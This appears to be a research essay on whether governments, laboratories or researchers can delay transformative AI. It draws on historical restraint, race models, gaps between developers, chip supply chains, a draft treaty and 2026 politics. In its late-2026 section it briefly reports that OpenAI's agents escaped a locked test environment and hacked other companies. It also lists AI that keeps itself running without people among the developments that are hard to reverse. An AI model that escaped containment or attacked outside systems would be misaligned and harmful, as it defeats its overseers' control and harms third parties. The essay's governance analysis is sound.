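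Some of the other cases come closer to a fair test. Solar geoengineering would start cooling the planet within months, faster than any other method. Challenge trials might have brought vaccines sooner in the middle of a pandemic. Korzekwa compares the trillions of dollars a year that geoengineering might be worth with the roughly $2 trillion a year that the world spent on defence and the $100 billion or so that it was then investing in AI. So people have resisted benefits that were quick, very large and hard to get in any other way. But most of those benefits would have gone to the public rather than to the companies and governments that held back.

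Nuclear weapons did benefit the governments that built them, and their history supports both sides. Most states that started or considered a programme gave it up, and some of those had the protection of a nuclear-armed ally as a substitute. AI may have a similar substitute, since a country that can rent a good model from a foreign company has less need to build its own. But nobody stopped the first country from building the bomb. Restraint limited how many countries had it, whereas when AI arrives depends on whoever succeeds first.

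Drago replies that people can create a substitute on purpose, as they did with renewable energy. He wants developers to do the same for AI by building tools that make workers productive enough to compete with full automation. He expects people to pay a lot for anything that keeps them in work. But he warns that this market could collapse if too many people lose their jobs first, because they could no longer afford the tools. Renewable energy needed decades of support, and AI developers may not have that long.

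Matthew Barnett and colleagues concede that governments may be able to delay a technology, but that concession matters more than they allow. They count the American limits on encryption as a failure because the limits collapsed within five years. A five-year delay to transformative AI would be more than twice as long as the delay Amodei thinks could greatly reduce the risk. The comparison is loose, though, because the encryption rules slowed the spread of existing software and didn't delay its invention. Grace suspects that people who discuss AI tend to treat a temporary delay as no delay at all.

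### Who gains, and who could build it

Korzekwa expects developers to capture the value of AI more easily than anyone could capture that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Many other people now have a stake in AI. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that about 40% of the American stock market depends on expectations about AI. A government that stopped development would therefore reduce the savings of many of its voters, a problem no government faced when it banned cloning.

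Maas lists several features that seem to have helped people hold back from a technology on their own, without an agreement:

- The project had a long way to go, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable uses along the way.
- One institution controlled the work.
- The public disliked the technology.

Maas judged in 2022 that these features were absent or weaker for AI. AI has since become much more profitable at each step, so the first feature is even weaker now. The second explains why DARPA could end its Strategic Computing Initiative by cutting the budget, but no single organisation could end AI research that way. Maas may have been too pessimistic about the third, since residents in many places now oppose data centres, and the American movement against nuclear power also began with local protests. He adds that AI lacks many of the features that have helped countries agree to ban weapons.

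The small number of countries leading AI development makes restraint more feasible. Peter Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, that the United States and China are the main actors. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a world with "a sizable number of actors" able to build powerful AI. That is true of companies, but the two governments could restrict most of the leading developers. By contrast, dozens of countries could pay for solar geoengineering, and all of them have held back.

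AI is harder to supervise than nuclear power. Regulators soon know when a company starts to build a reactor, but a data centre that trains an AI model may look just like one that updates a search engine. Korzekwa thinks the lessons of nuclear power will apply better if powerful AI needs large facilities and easily tracked equipment. For now it does, since most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres.

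Restrictions on nuclear power also held back its development, because companies that built few reactors had little chance to learn how to build them cheaply. Korzekwa is unsure whether limits on selling AI would work the same way, since a developer might be able to improve a dangerous system without releasing it. But such limits would take away the revenue that helps pay for chips.

### Norms among researchers

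Much of the past restraint came from professional norms. If Pfizer had infected volunteers with COVID-19 in defiance of regulators, Korzekwa expects it would have lost its standing among doctors and might not have survived as a company. He hopes people will come to see building AI in defiance of regulations as equally villainous, but he doubts norms can do as much for AI as they did for medicine or climate science. Climate scientists kept geoengineering off limits while hardly anyone worked on it, but AI is a large, established field in which many people have invested their careers. Norms in medicine and nuclear power also worked by making people follow regulations, but it is hard to write a regulation that separates dangerous AI from the rest.

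Researchers' attitudes have changed since Korzekwa wrote in 2023. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading laboratories, including some senior executives, asked the US government to help build the means to slow AI development if necessary, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). When Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slower pace in September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk responded favourably. But *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's more detailed proposals for legislation were poorly received outside Anthropic.

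This is still far from a taboo like the one on geoengineering experiments. The AI researchers who signed the July statement want everyone to slow down together, and most of them are still building more capable models.

### When the builder is also in danger

AI Impacts looked for cases in which people held back because of harm to others. AI could also harm whoever builds it, and Grace argues that this changes the incentives. She points out that hardly anyone eats sand, and no treaty is needed to prevent it. If building advanced AI would probably kill the builder, a rival's programme is no reason to start your own.

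She illustrates this with a simple game in which two players each decide whether to build. A player who builds loses 1 unit. A player who builds alone also takes everything the other has, which is worth 10. But if either player builds, there is a chance *p* of a catastrophe in which both lose 10 and nobody gains anything. A player who builds alone can expect −1 + 10(1 − p) − 10p, or 9 − 20p. The table shows one player's expected result for each combination of choices.

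| | The rival holds back | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| The player holds back | 0 | −10 |
| The player builds | 9 − 20p | −1 − 10p |

Whatever the rival does, the player does better by building if *p* is below 45%, as in an ordinary arms race, and by holding back if *p* is above 90%. In between, the player does best by doing the same as the rival. Two players who both expect a 50% chance of catastrophe would be content to hold back, as long as each trusted the other to do so.

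Grace stresses that the numbers are invented. Extinction is surely much worse than losing to a rival, and if its harm is set at 100 instead of 10, building alone stops being worthwhile once *p* exceeds about 8%. Grace cites a survey in which the typical machine-learning researcher put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5 to 10%, so the 8% threshold is within the range of ordinary opinion. But if the rival is already building, the player should still build unless *p* is above 90%, because, by assumption, a second builder adds no danger. Fear of catastrophe is therefore a good reason to join a general halt but a much weaker reason to stop alone.

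Axios calls the laboratories' position a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would gain by carrying on even if all the others stopped. If the laboratories fear a catastrophe enough, they are instead in the middle range of Grace's game, where a laboratory that trusted its rivals to stop would have no reason to cheat. That would make an agreement much easier to keep.

In another of Grace's models, players divide their effort between safety and speed. Even when the danger is fairly small and the rival puts no effort into safety, a player's best strategy can be to work only on safety, because the rival can use some of the results. Grace doesn't think these models are very good, but they show that racing is not always the best response to a rival who races.

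Her argument has two weaknesses. First, as she acknowledges, some people may be irrational or have unusual values. Optimists are a more common problem, because one developer who thinks the danger is small may build even if all the others are afraid. Peter Barnett argues that the leaders of AI companies tend to believe in the benefits of advanced AI. Second, safety research can make people more willing to build. If it convinced both players that *p* had fallen from 50% to 20%, they would be back in an arms race. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear history, describes a model in which investment in safety raises the overall risk by encouraging developers to release immature systems sooner.

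### How much harm one breach does

Most past limits on technology lasted even though some people broke them. He Jiankui's experiment led to three gene-edited children and stricter laws. The danger from nuclear waste grows with the number of power plants, so building half as many roughly halves it. Korzekwa warns that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, even rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

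A breach would also be hard to undo. According to Peter Barnett, a leading model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. The numbers that make up the best open models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on an ordinary portable drive. Nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy.

One secret system would be less likely to end a delay in AI's economic effects, because transforming an economy takes far more chips than running one copy of a model and would be hard to hide. Restraint too incomplete to prevent a disaster might therefore still delay transformative AI by several years.

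### Eventual arrival and the date

The earlier cases give little reason to think that people could prevent transformative AI permanently. A ban with a 2% chance of collapsing each year would have an 82% chance of lasting ten years but only a 13% chance of lasting a hundred. For AI, the yearly risk would probably rise, because better algorithms would let smaller groups train dangerous models, and Peter Barnett considers such progress almost impossible to reverse. Restraint on a technology this valuable has never lasted for centuries. The Tokugawa shoguns came closest with firearms, but they had no powerful neighbours to force them to change course.

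Restraint has delayed some technologies by decades, even when they promised enormous benefits, so a large payoff does not by itself determine when a technology arrives. AI offers its builders more, and sooner, than geoengineering or cloning did, so a similar effort to restrain it would probably delay it for less time. But even a delay of a few years would refute the claim that its arrival date is fixed.

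Restraint would also have to begin soon. American opponents of nuclear power took more than a decade to get from local protests to a near halt in construction. Hatz found that researchers often cite the speed of AI development as a reason nuclear institutions would be a poor model for AI. They also note that AI has had no event like Hiroshima to convince governments of the danger. Governments can move faster after a shock. Between 1944 and 1951, political leaders seriously discussed placing all dangerous nuclear work under international control. Britain took four years to outlaw reproductive cloning after the announcement of Dolly the sheep. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will outperform the best human AI researchers in 2027, governments have much less time than that.

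## How much can one laboratory, researcher or government change the date?

Many people who work on AI say that stopping would achieve nothing, because somebody else would soon do the same work. Matthew Barnett and colleagues rely on this replaceability argument when they tell engineers that their only choice is to hasten full automation or wait for others to do so. How long it would take others to do the work depends on what the competing laboratories have in common.

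### Two models of the race

Suppose five laboratories are trying to build transformative AI, and each has the same constant chance of succeeding each month, whatever the others do. If one laboratory alone would take 20 years on average, the first success among the five would take an average of 20/5 = 4 years. If one drops out, the average rises to 20/4 = 5 years.

That extra year is an average of two outcomes. Four times in five, another laboratory would have come first anyway, so the date doesn't change. One time in five, the laboratory that dropped out would have come first, and its exit delays the date by five years on average. Losing a laboratory with more talent and chips than the others would cause a longer average delay. If it had 40% of the combined chance of success, its exit would raise the average wait from 4 years to 6.7.

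Suppose instead that all five follow the same trend in computing power and methods, each with its own lag. The leader would succeed in four years and the runner-up six months later. Losing the leader would delay transformative AI by six months, but losing any one of the others would not change the date.

Reality probably lies between these two models. Suppose nobody can succeed until computing power reaches a certain level, and after that each laboratory has a constant chance of success. In every row of the table, the total wait with five laboratories is four years, and only the part spent waiting for computing power varies.

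| Wait for enough computing power | Further wait with five laboratories | Further wait with four | Delay from losing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 years | 5 years | 12 months |
| 2 years | 2 years | 2.5 years | 6 months |
| 3 years | 1 year | 1.25 years | 3 months |

The replaceability argument is therefore strongest when shared causes, such as the supply of computing power, drive every laboratory's progress. But in that case, a decision that held back computing power by a year would delay all five laboratories by a year.

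The models also predict different gaps between competitors. If the five laboratories were independent, the second would succeed an average of five years after the first. If they follow a shared trend, the gap could be a few weeks.

### How far apart are the developers?

The leading laboratories are close to one another in ability. Epoch AI tracks which model has the highest score on its index of abilities. GPT-4 led for 352 days from March 2023. Between the end of that lead and June 2026, seventeen models led, for a median of about seven weeks each. Companies stay ahead for longer than that, because the next model to lead is often their own. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days in 2024, and then OpenAI's o1 led for another 98.

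People who compare the models' answers also see little difference. Stanford HAI (2026) reports that four companies were within 25 points of one another on the Arena leaderboard in March 2026. Anthropic was 22 points ahead of fourth-placed OpenAI, which means people would prefer the answer from Anthropic's model about 53% of the time.

Chinese developers and open models are further behind. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has measured the gap for China's DeepSeek V4 Pro. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports an estimate by Britain's AI Security Institute of the gap in cyber abilities, such as breaking into computer systems. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a more recent estimate.

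| Who is behind | When | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese models, behind American ones | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, behind the best models | April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Open models, behind closed ones | January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Open models, in cyber abilities | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months | Semafor |
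| Open models, in cyber abilities | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

The four-month figure measures the gap until an open model's score is not clearly lower. If the score has to be higher, the gap is six months.

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the best American models at front-end coding, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). It did much worse on other work. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a British and American test in which models attempted a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

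Most published estimates of the gap between AI developers measure how long ago the leader had the follower's current ability. The replaceability argument depends instead on how long the follower will take to reach the leader's current level. The blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated both in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* Moonshot's Kimi K3 was about as good overall as the best American models of five months earlier. But on its trend at the time, Moonshot would not match Anthropic's Mythos Preview until December 2026, more than eight months after Anthropic announced it. The second gap is longer because Anthropic's models had been improving faster than Moonshot's. Laboratories also use their models before releasing them, and Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview at least six weeks before the announcement.

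All these gaps are much shorter than the five years that the independent model predicts, so the shared trend describes them better. That will remain true only if the followers keep increasing their spending. Fogelson and colleagues point out that better chips and algorithms help everyone, but the leaders' budgets are growing as well. At the rates estimated earlier, a leader's effective compute grows about 15-fold a year, and that of a developer with a fixed budget grows about 4.5-fold. If both started from the same point, the second developer would need 3.6 years to reach the level the leader reaches in two.

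### What followers take from the leader

The gaps would probably be longer if the followers had no leader to learn from. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, finds that the gap between open and closed models widens and narrows in cycles. One laboratory pulls ahead with an advance, such as training models to reason at length, and the others work out what it did and catch up. The leader is easier to replace late in a cycle, when everyone is improving a known method, than at the start, when someone has to find a new one.

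Just knowing that something works makes it much easier to reproduce. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although little information was public. But copying still requires research. The Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu use much more computing power for experiments than for their final training runs.

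Followers can also train on the leader's outputs. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that this lets them reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, though probably not ten times less. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a threefold to fivefold reduction equals five to seven months of progress. Without those outputs, a follower now seven months behind might be a year or more behind.

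Kimi K3's uneven results fit this explanation. The Decoder reports that the US government's science adviser accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and argues that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is weak at cyber attacks. The public versions of American models have safeguards against helping with such attacks, so a follower would have fewer outputs to copy. But Moonshot may instead have put more effort into coding.

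If one leading laboratory stopped, followers could still learn from the others. Followers would lose much more if all the leaders stopped at once.

### How one developer changes what others do

Both models assume that the other laboratories carry on as before. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 shows how wrong that assumption can be. By the following March, Microsoft had agreed to invest a reported $10 billion in OpenAI, Google had announced a rival called Bard, and Baidu had presented one in China. Nvidia's quarterly sales to data centres rose from $4.3 billion in early 2023 to $22.6 billion a year later.

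Other companies had similar technology before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Google had shown a conversational model, LaMDA, in 2021, and Anthropic had a version of Claude ready in the spring of 2022 but chose not to release it. ChatGPT's release started the AI boom, but OpenAI had already trained GPT-4, and releasing that model might have had a similar effect a few months later. ChatGPT by itself may therefore have brought the boom forward by less than a year. If OpenAI had been as cautious as Anthropic and Google, the boom could have come later still.

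A laboratory can change the date more by attracting rivals than by dropping out. In the independent model, a release that drew in five more laboratories of equal strength would cut the expected wait from four years to two, while one laboratory's exit would add a year. Releases can also change how rivals work. According to Epoch AI, Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

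Restraint could persuade others to stop or help them move faster. If one laboratory's exit convinced a second to stop, the wait in the independent model would rise from four years to 6.7. If the first laboratory's staff and chips instead went to the remaining four and made them 25% faster, the wait would stay at four years.

Grace discusses the objection that calls for restraint mostly slow down careful developers, which lets reckless ones build transformative AI first. This is a serious problem for a developer only a few weeks ahead, because it can't stop for longer than that without losing its lead. She replies that being first is of little use to a careful developer that doesn't know how to make its AI safe. She also points out that a country's fear of its rival gives the rival influence. If only fear of China keeps the United States from slowing down, China is well placed to propose that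 both slow down.

A leader can also slow its followers without stopping its own work, by publishing less or by restricting who can use its best models. That would widen its lead, so a later decision to stop would delay transformative AI by more.

### Individual researchers

Most researchers have very little effect on the date. Suppose each of the five independent laboratories employs 500 equally productive researchers. Each researcher does 1/2,500 of the work, so if one resigns and nobody takes over that share, the first success is delayed by about 14 hours. If the person who resigned did as much work as a hundred average colleagues, the delay would be two months.

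The eight people at Google who described the transformer in June 2017 are among the best candidates for researchers who made a large difference to the date. The transformer processes all the words of a text at once during training, instead of one after another, so it makes much better use of AI chips. A month earlier, a team at Facebook had published a translation system that did this in another way. Since others were working on the same problem, the field would probably have found something similar within a few years without the Google team.

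"Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, had eight authors. All of them had left Google by 2023, and Google's models kept improving. In 2024 Google paid a reported $2.7 billion in a deal that brought back one of them, Noam Shazeer. A company will pay a great deal to be a few months ahead of its competitors, so we can't infer much from the price about his effect on when transformative AI arrives.

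The decision to train very large models also had several sources. Researchers at Baidu reported in 2017 that a model's errors fall predictably as it gets bigger and learns from more data. A group at OpenAI that included Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei published a more influential study of the same pattern in January 2020, and OpenAI released GPT-3 that year.

By a rough calculation, GPT-3 was about eight months ahead of the trend in model size. In February 2019 the largest well-known language model was OpenAI's GPT-2, with 1.5 billion adjustable numbers. A year later it was Microsoft's Turing-NLG, with 17 billion. At that pace, somebody would have reached GPT-3's 175 billion in about January 2021. OpenAI reached it in May 2020. The true lead could well be larger, because OpenAI had helped to set the pace with GPT-2.

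These researchers had more influence than most partly because of where they worked. Epoch AI observes that many of the most notable innovations, including scaling laws and reasoning models, came from the organisations with the most computing power. Kaplan and Amodei could act on their findings because OpenAI was willing to pay for GPT-3.

### A government that controls a supplier

A government that regulates a company every laboratory depends on can change the date much more than a single laboratory can. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes nearly all of the leading AI chips, and two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory those chips use.

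Chip-equipment suppliers such as ASML are harder to replace than an AI laboratory. ASML and its partners spent about two decades developing extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines for mass production. A competitor would know that the technology works but would still need mirrors, lasers and thousands of other parts that few companies can make.

If the Dutch government stopped ASML from selling the machines, the ban would have little effect at first. Chipmakers could keep using the machines they already had, at least while they could get spare parts and servicing, and developers could keep using their chips. But if the ban eventually halved the growth of computing power, the model of Whitfill and colleagues implies that it could delay an AI with a one-month time horizon by up to 16 months at the recent pace of progress. The Netherlands would face enormous pressure from its allies to lift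 the ban. The government could impose a ban if it tried, which makes one feasible in Beardsley's sense, but it is very unlikely to try alone.

The United States has the most control over the date, since it governs Nvidia and most of the leading laboratories. If it halted all these companies, the date would depend mainly on China. Chinese developers might need about nine months to reach the present American level, plus five to seven months because they would have no new American outputs to learn from, for a total of 14 to 16 months before allowing for their shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that a large Huawei data centre built with Chinese chips has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, in Tennessee.

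China's shortage of chips could make the delay from an American halt considerably longer, but the shortage may not last. Epoch AI thinks China is unlikely to narrow the gap much within two or three years and has a better chance of catching up in chip production after that. An American halt would also leave many chips idle. If the US government let their owners sell them abroad or rent them to foreign developers, much of the delay would disappear.

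## Could governments acting together hold it back, and for how long?

The most detailed plan for stopping AI development in both the United States and China comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) includes the full text of a draft treaty. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. But it would stop development earlier, before AI could automate AI research, so it would probably hold back transformative AI too.

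One proposal estimates that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The proposal therefore calls for the two governments to lead a coalition that eventually includes nearly every state.

### What the agreement would require

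The agreement is built around two compute thresholds, which are legal limits on the training compute that developers may use without permission.

| Training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | Anyone may train |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The coalition must approve and monitor the training |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Nobody may train |

The agreement's upper limit is strict enough that it would have banned DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese reasoning model of January 2025, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. People could go on using existing models.

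To enforce the limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s running at half their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic would need about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations. Governments would look for existing chips using sales records, compulsory reporting, electricity use and inspections, and track new ones from the factory. Inspectors would at first work inside the data centres, checking whether the chips were training new models or running old ones. Scher and colleagues hope that tamper-resistant devices on the chips can later do some of this checking.

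The agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable or undermines verification. It would exempt applications with a narrow purpose, such as self-driving cars. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do the banned research, few enough for officials to interview them about their work.

Countries that broke the rules or refused to join would face export controls and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could disrupt a dangerous project, in extreme cases by military force. The halt would last until researchers had solved enough of the alignment problem, perhaps for decades.

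### Few factories and few owners

Such an agreement is conceivable mainly because AI chips depend on so few companies. Inspectors could watch every factory of ASML, TSMC and the main makers of high-bandwidth memory, and ASML sold only 44 of its extreme-ultraviolet machines in 2024. Peter Barnett, who helped write the draft agreement, notes that new ways of manufacturing chips have taken decades to mature, so this concentration is unlikely to disappear soon.

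The finished chips are concentrated too. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues catalogued about 500 AI supercomputers in 2025 and found that roughly 75% of their combined computing performance was in the United States and 15% in China. The two governments that would lead the agreement could therefore inspect, on their own territory, the supercomputers that provide about 90% of that performance.

Chips that companies have already sold are harder to track than new ones. If the world had 20 million AI chips and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 200,000 would still be more than enough to train a leading model, which takes 10,000 to 100,000. An agreement that covered only new chips would soon cover most of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues reject this option because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

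### How better algorithms erode a threshold

As algorithms improve, a fixed compute threshold gradually stops working. Suppose the limit is *R* times below the training compute that a dangerous model needs today, and that algorithmic progress cuts this need by a factor of *g* each year. Developers can train a dangerous model within the limit after

T = ln *R* / ln *g*

years. The table uses four of the estimates of algorithmic progress discussed earlier.

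| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Limit 10 times below the dangerous level | 100 times below | 1,000 times below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 5.1 years | 10.2 years | 15.3 years |
| 3× | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 6.3 years |
| 10× | 1.0 year | 2.0 years | 3.0 years |
| 60× | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.7 years |

The 60-fold rate for catching up is probably too high under the agreement. Developers could still learn from today's largest models, but nobody would be building larger ones to copy. With training compute capped, progress might be closer to the 1.57-fold rate measured at a small, fixed scale.

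The margin *R* is even harder to estimate, because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs. Scher and colleagues therefore set the limit well below the compute of the largest existing models.

Governments could make the agreement last longer by lowering the threshold as algorithms improved, but they would also have to lower the number of chips that people may own without monitoring. If algorithms improved threefold each year, a limit of 16 chips would fall to one in two and a half years. If they improved 60-fold each year, it would take eight months. Eventually the rules would have to cover home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

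The alternative is to slow the research. If the ban cut algorithmic progress from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, a hundredfold margin would last 25 years instead of 4.2. The ban would not have to stop all progress, but one breakthrough could use up much of the margin. By one estimate, the transformer alone cut the compute needed 7.2-fold, equivalent to 1.8 years of progress at the threefold rate.

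AI that can do research is a more serious problem. Interviewing ten thousand scientists achieves little if a laboratory's existing models can find better algorithms without them. In 2025, Scher and colleagues thought their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it then. The plan allowed unrestricted use of existing models because those models were not dangerous. Since then, AI has begun to speed up AI research noticeably. An agreement signed now would probably have to require monitoring of how people use the best models as well as how they train new ones.

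A fixed threshold alone would therefore probably hold for one to ten years. A delay of decades would also need limits on research by people and by AI, which nobody has yet tried to enforce.

### What governments could lose by waiting

Peter Barnett lists 15 developments that would make AI harder to restrain, and judges how hard each would be to reverse.

| Difficulty of reversing it | Developments |
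|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new methods that need far less compute; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can keep itself running without people |
| Difficult | Chips in too many places to find; chip factories in many more countries; large training runs spread across small sites; failure of research limits; economies that depend on AI; a world with more rival powers |
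| Reversible | Distrust of the monitoring equipment; political influence of AI companies; governments' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Most of the reversible problems are political, while the almost irreversible ones involve knowledge or software. A government that turns inspectors away in 2027 can admit them in 2030. But if algorithms improved threefold a year in the meantime, each unmonitored chip would be as useful for training a model as 27 were in 2027.

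Nobody can tell in advance when restraint will become impossible, so Peter Barnett recommends acting early with measures that cost little. Governments could find out where chips are now and require new ones to report their location. They could keep chipmaking equipment out of countries unlikely to accept inspections, and encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips. The United States and China could also start telling each other where their large data centres are. These measures would make a later agreement easier to enforce without slowing AI development.

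His ratings are subjective, and he already favours a halt. Still, it is hard to dispute that people can change a policy more easily than they can forget an algorithm.

### Objections to an agreement

The United States and China do not trust each other, and each would suspect the other of hiding chips. Peter Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union distrusted each other too, yet under the START treaties they allowed intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites. But checking how someone uses a chip is harder than counting missiles. If neither side trusted the monitoring equipment, both could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it, but they would then lose all the benefits of existing AI.

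Governments might also run secret programmes, though inspectors should make these harder to hide than the Soviet biological weapons programme was. A secret AI programme would need many chips, a lot of electricity and some of the few people who can do the research, and other governments might notice if they disappeared from public work. Military data centres are the weak point, because a government may refuse to let foreigners inspect them even if it has nothing to hide. Scher and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict how well their measures would work, and that a leader who feared a rival's secret project might abandon the agreement and build superintelligence first.

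A country could also leave openly. Because the agreement would let countries keep their existing chips, it could start training again quickly, and any chips made during the halt would add to the overhang. Destroying the chips and the factories would prevent a quick restart, since rebuilding them might take a decade or more. Scher and colleagues chose to keep them so that people could go on using today's AI. That choice means countries give up less by joining, but it also makes the agreement easier to leave.

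The agreement would still require large sacrifices. AI companies could continue to sell their existing models, but investors have funded them in the expectation of much better ones. The United States would give up its lead. Patients might wait longer for new treatments, which matters a great deal to Dario Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The exemption for narrow applications would preserve some of these medical benefits, but probably not those that depend on more capable general models.

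Scher and colleagues reply that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that this is far more risk than people accept from nuclear power or any other industry. This is a strong argument for anyone who believes the estimate. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a thousand, or that a few years of careful work would remove most of the risk, could reasonably decide that a halt of several decades would give up too much.

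Finally, governments could abuse the powers that the agreement would give them to monitor computing and question researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest shared international control and narrowly defined powers as safeguards. They also argue that without an agreement, a private company may build superintelligence and leave perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That would be worse, but the agreement would still concentrate power, because the United States and China would at first be the only members of the council in charge and every other country would have to live with their decisions.

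### Political will in late 2026

Demand for a slowdown has grown quickly inside the AI industry. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked test environment and hacked at least two other companies. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training.

A week later, AI workers published "Pacing the Frontier", the letter asking the US government to help develop ways to slow AI down. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatures on the first day, including Amodei's. OpenAI endorsed the letter as a company, and its statement, quoted in thezvi's blog post *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, said that the world will at some point need to pace AI if development accelerates enough. Within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest laboratories all backed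 a slower pace, according to Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

The AI company leaders calling for limits want something much weaker than the agreement Scher and colleagues propose. In November Amodei outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control over the general pace of development. AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026) reports that he would let the government block training or releases. But he considers a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are large, and he thinks developers can make it safe.

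Amodei's speed limit is a period after training in which a developer may not use a new model to improve future ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days, but Anthropic adopted only 14, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, and found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in the meantime.

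If a company trained a new leading model every six months, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of its research for 8% of the time. A wait of 60 to 90 days would do so for a third to a half of the time. The actual slowdown would be smaller in both cases, because the company could continue its research with the previous model. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the AI race to driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and he wants the car to stop. In September he likened Amodei's proposals to slowing to 50 km/h, but after reading the details he changed this to 85 km/h.

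The US government has shown little interest in compulsory limits. *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (PBS News, 2026) reports that neither President Trump nor Congress was rushing to act in September. At the end of that month, Trump and six AI companies signed what *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) sums up the terms as companies pressing ahead and policing themselves.

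David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, has been the most prominent critic of compulsory limits. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he says fear of AI is "becoming a panic". *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks would rather make companies liable for the harm their products do than require official approval. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

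This argument has some merit. Anthropic is ahead, and Amodei wrote in September that coordination would let developers slow down without losing their commercial advantage. Karpf, who wants more regulation than Sacks does, also doubts that the industry should be trusted to police itself. But a rule can benefit Anthropic and still slow AI down. Liability has a different weakness, since courts can award damages only after the harm is done, which is little use in a global catastrophe.

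Cooperation with China has barely begun. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents to China. Scher and colleagues expect an agreement to start with small measures like this, but a hotline falls far short of the two countries inspecting each other's data centres. An agreement may well be feasible in Beardsley's sense, but neither government is currently trying to reach one.

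### How belief in inevitability affects what governments try

Governments are less likely to try to hold AI back if they think they can't succeed. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, looked for this belief in six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach sorted the 21 witnesses, many of them from technology companies, by the interests they represented, then grouped passages of testimony by theme. Industry witnesses and senators alike repeatedly expressed the ideas that AI will bring enormous benefits, that it is inevitable, and that American companies are serving the nation's values by building it.

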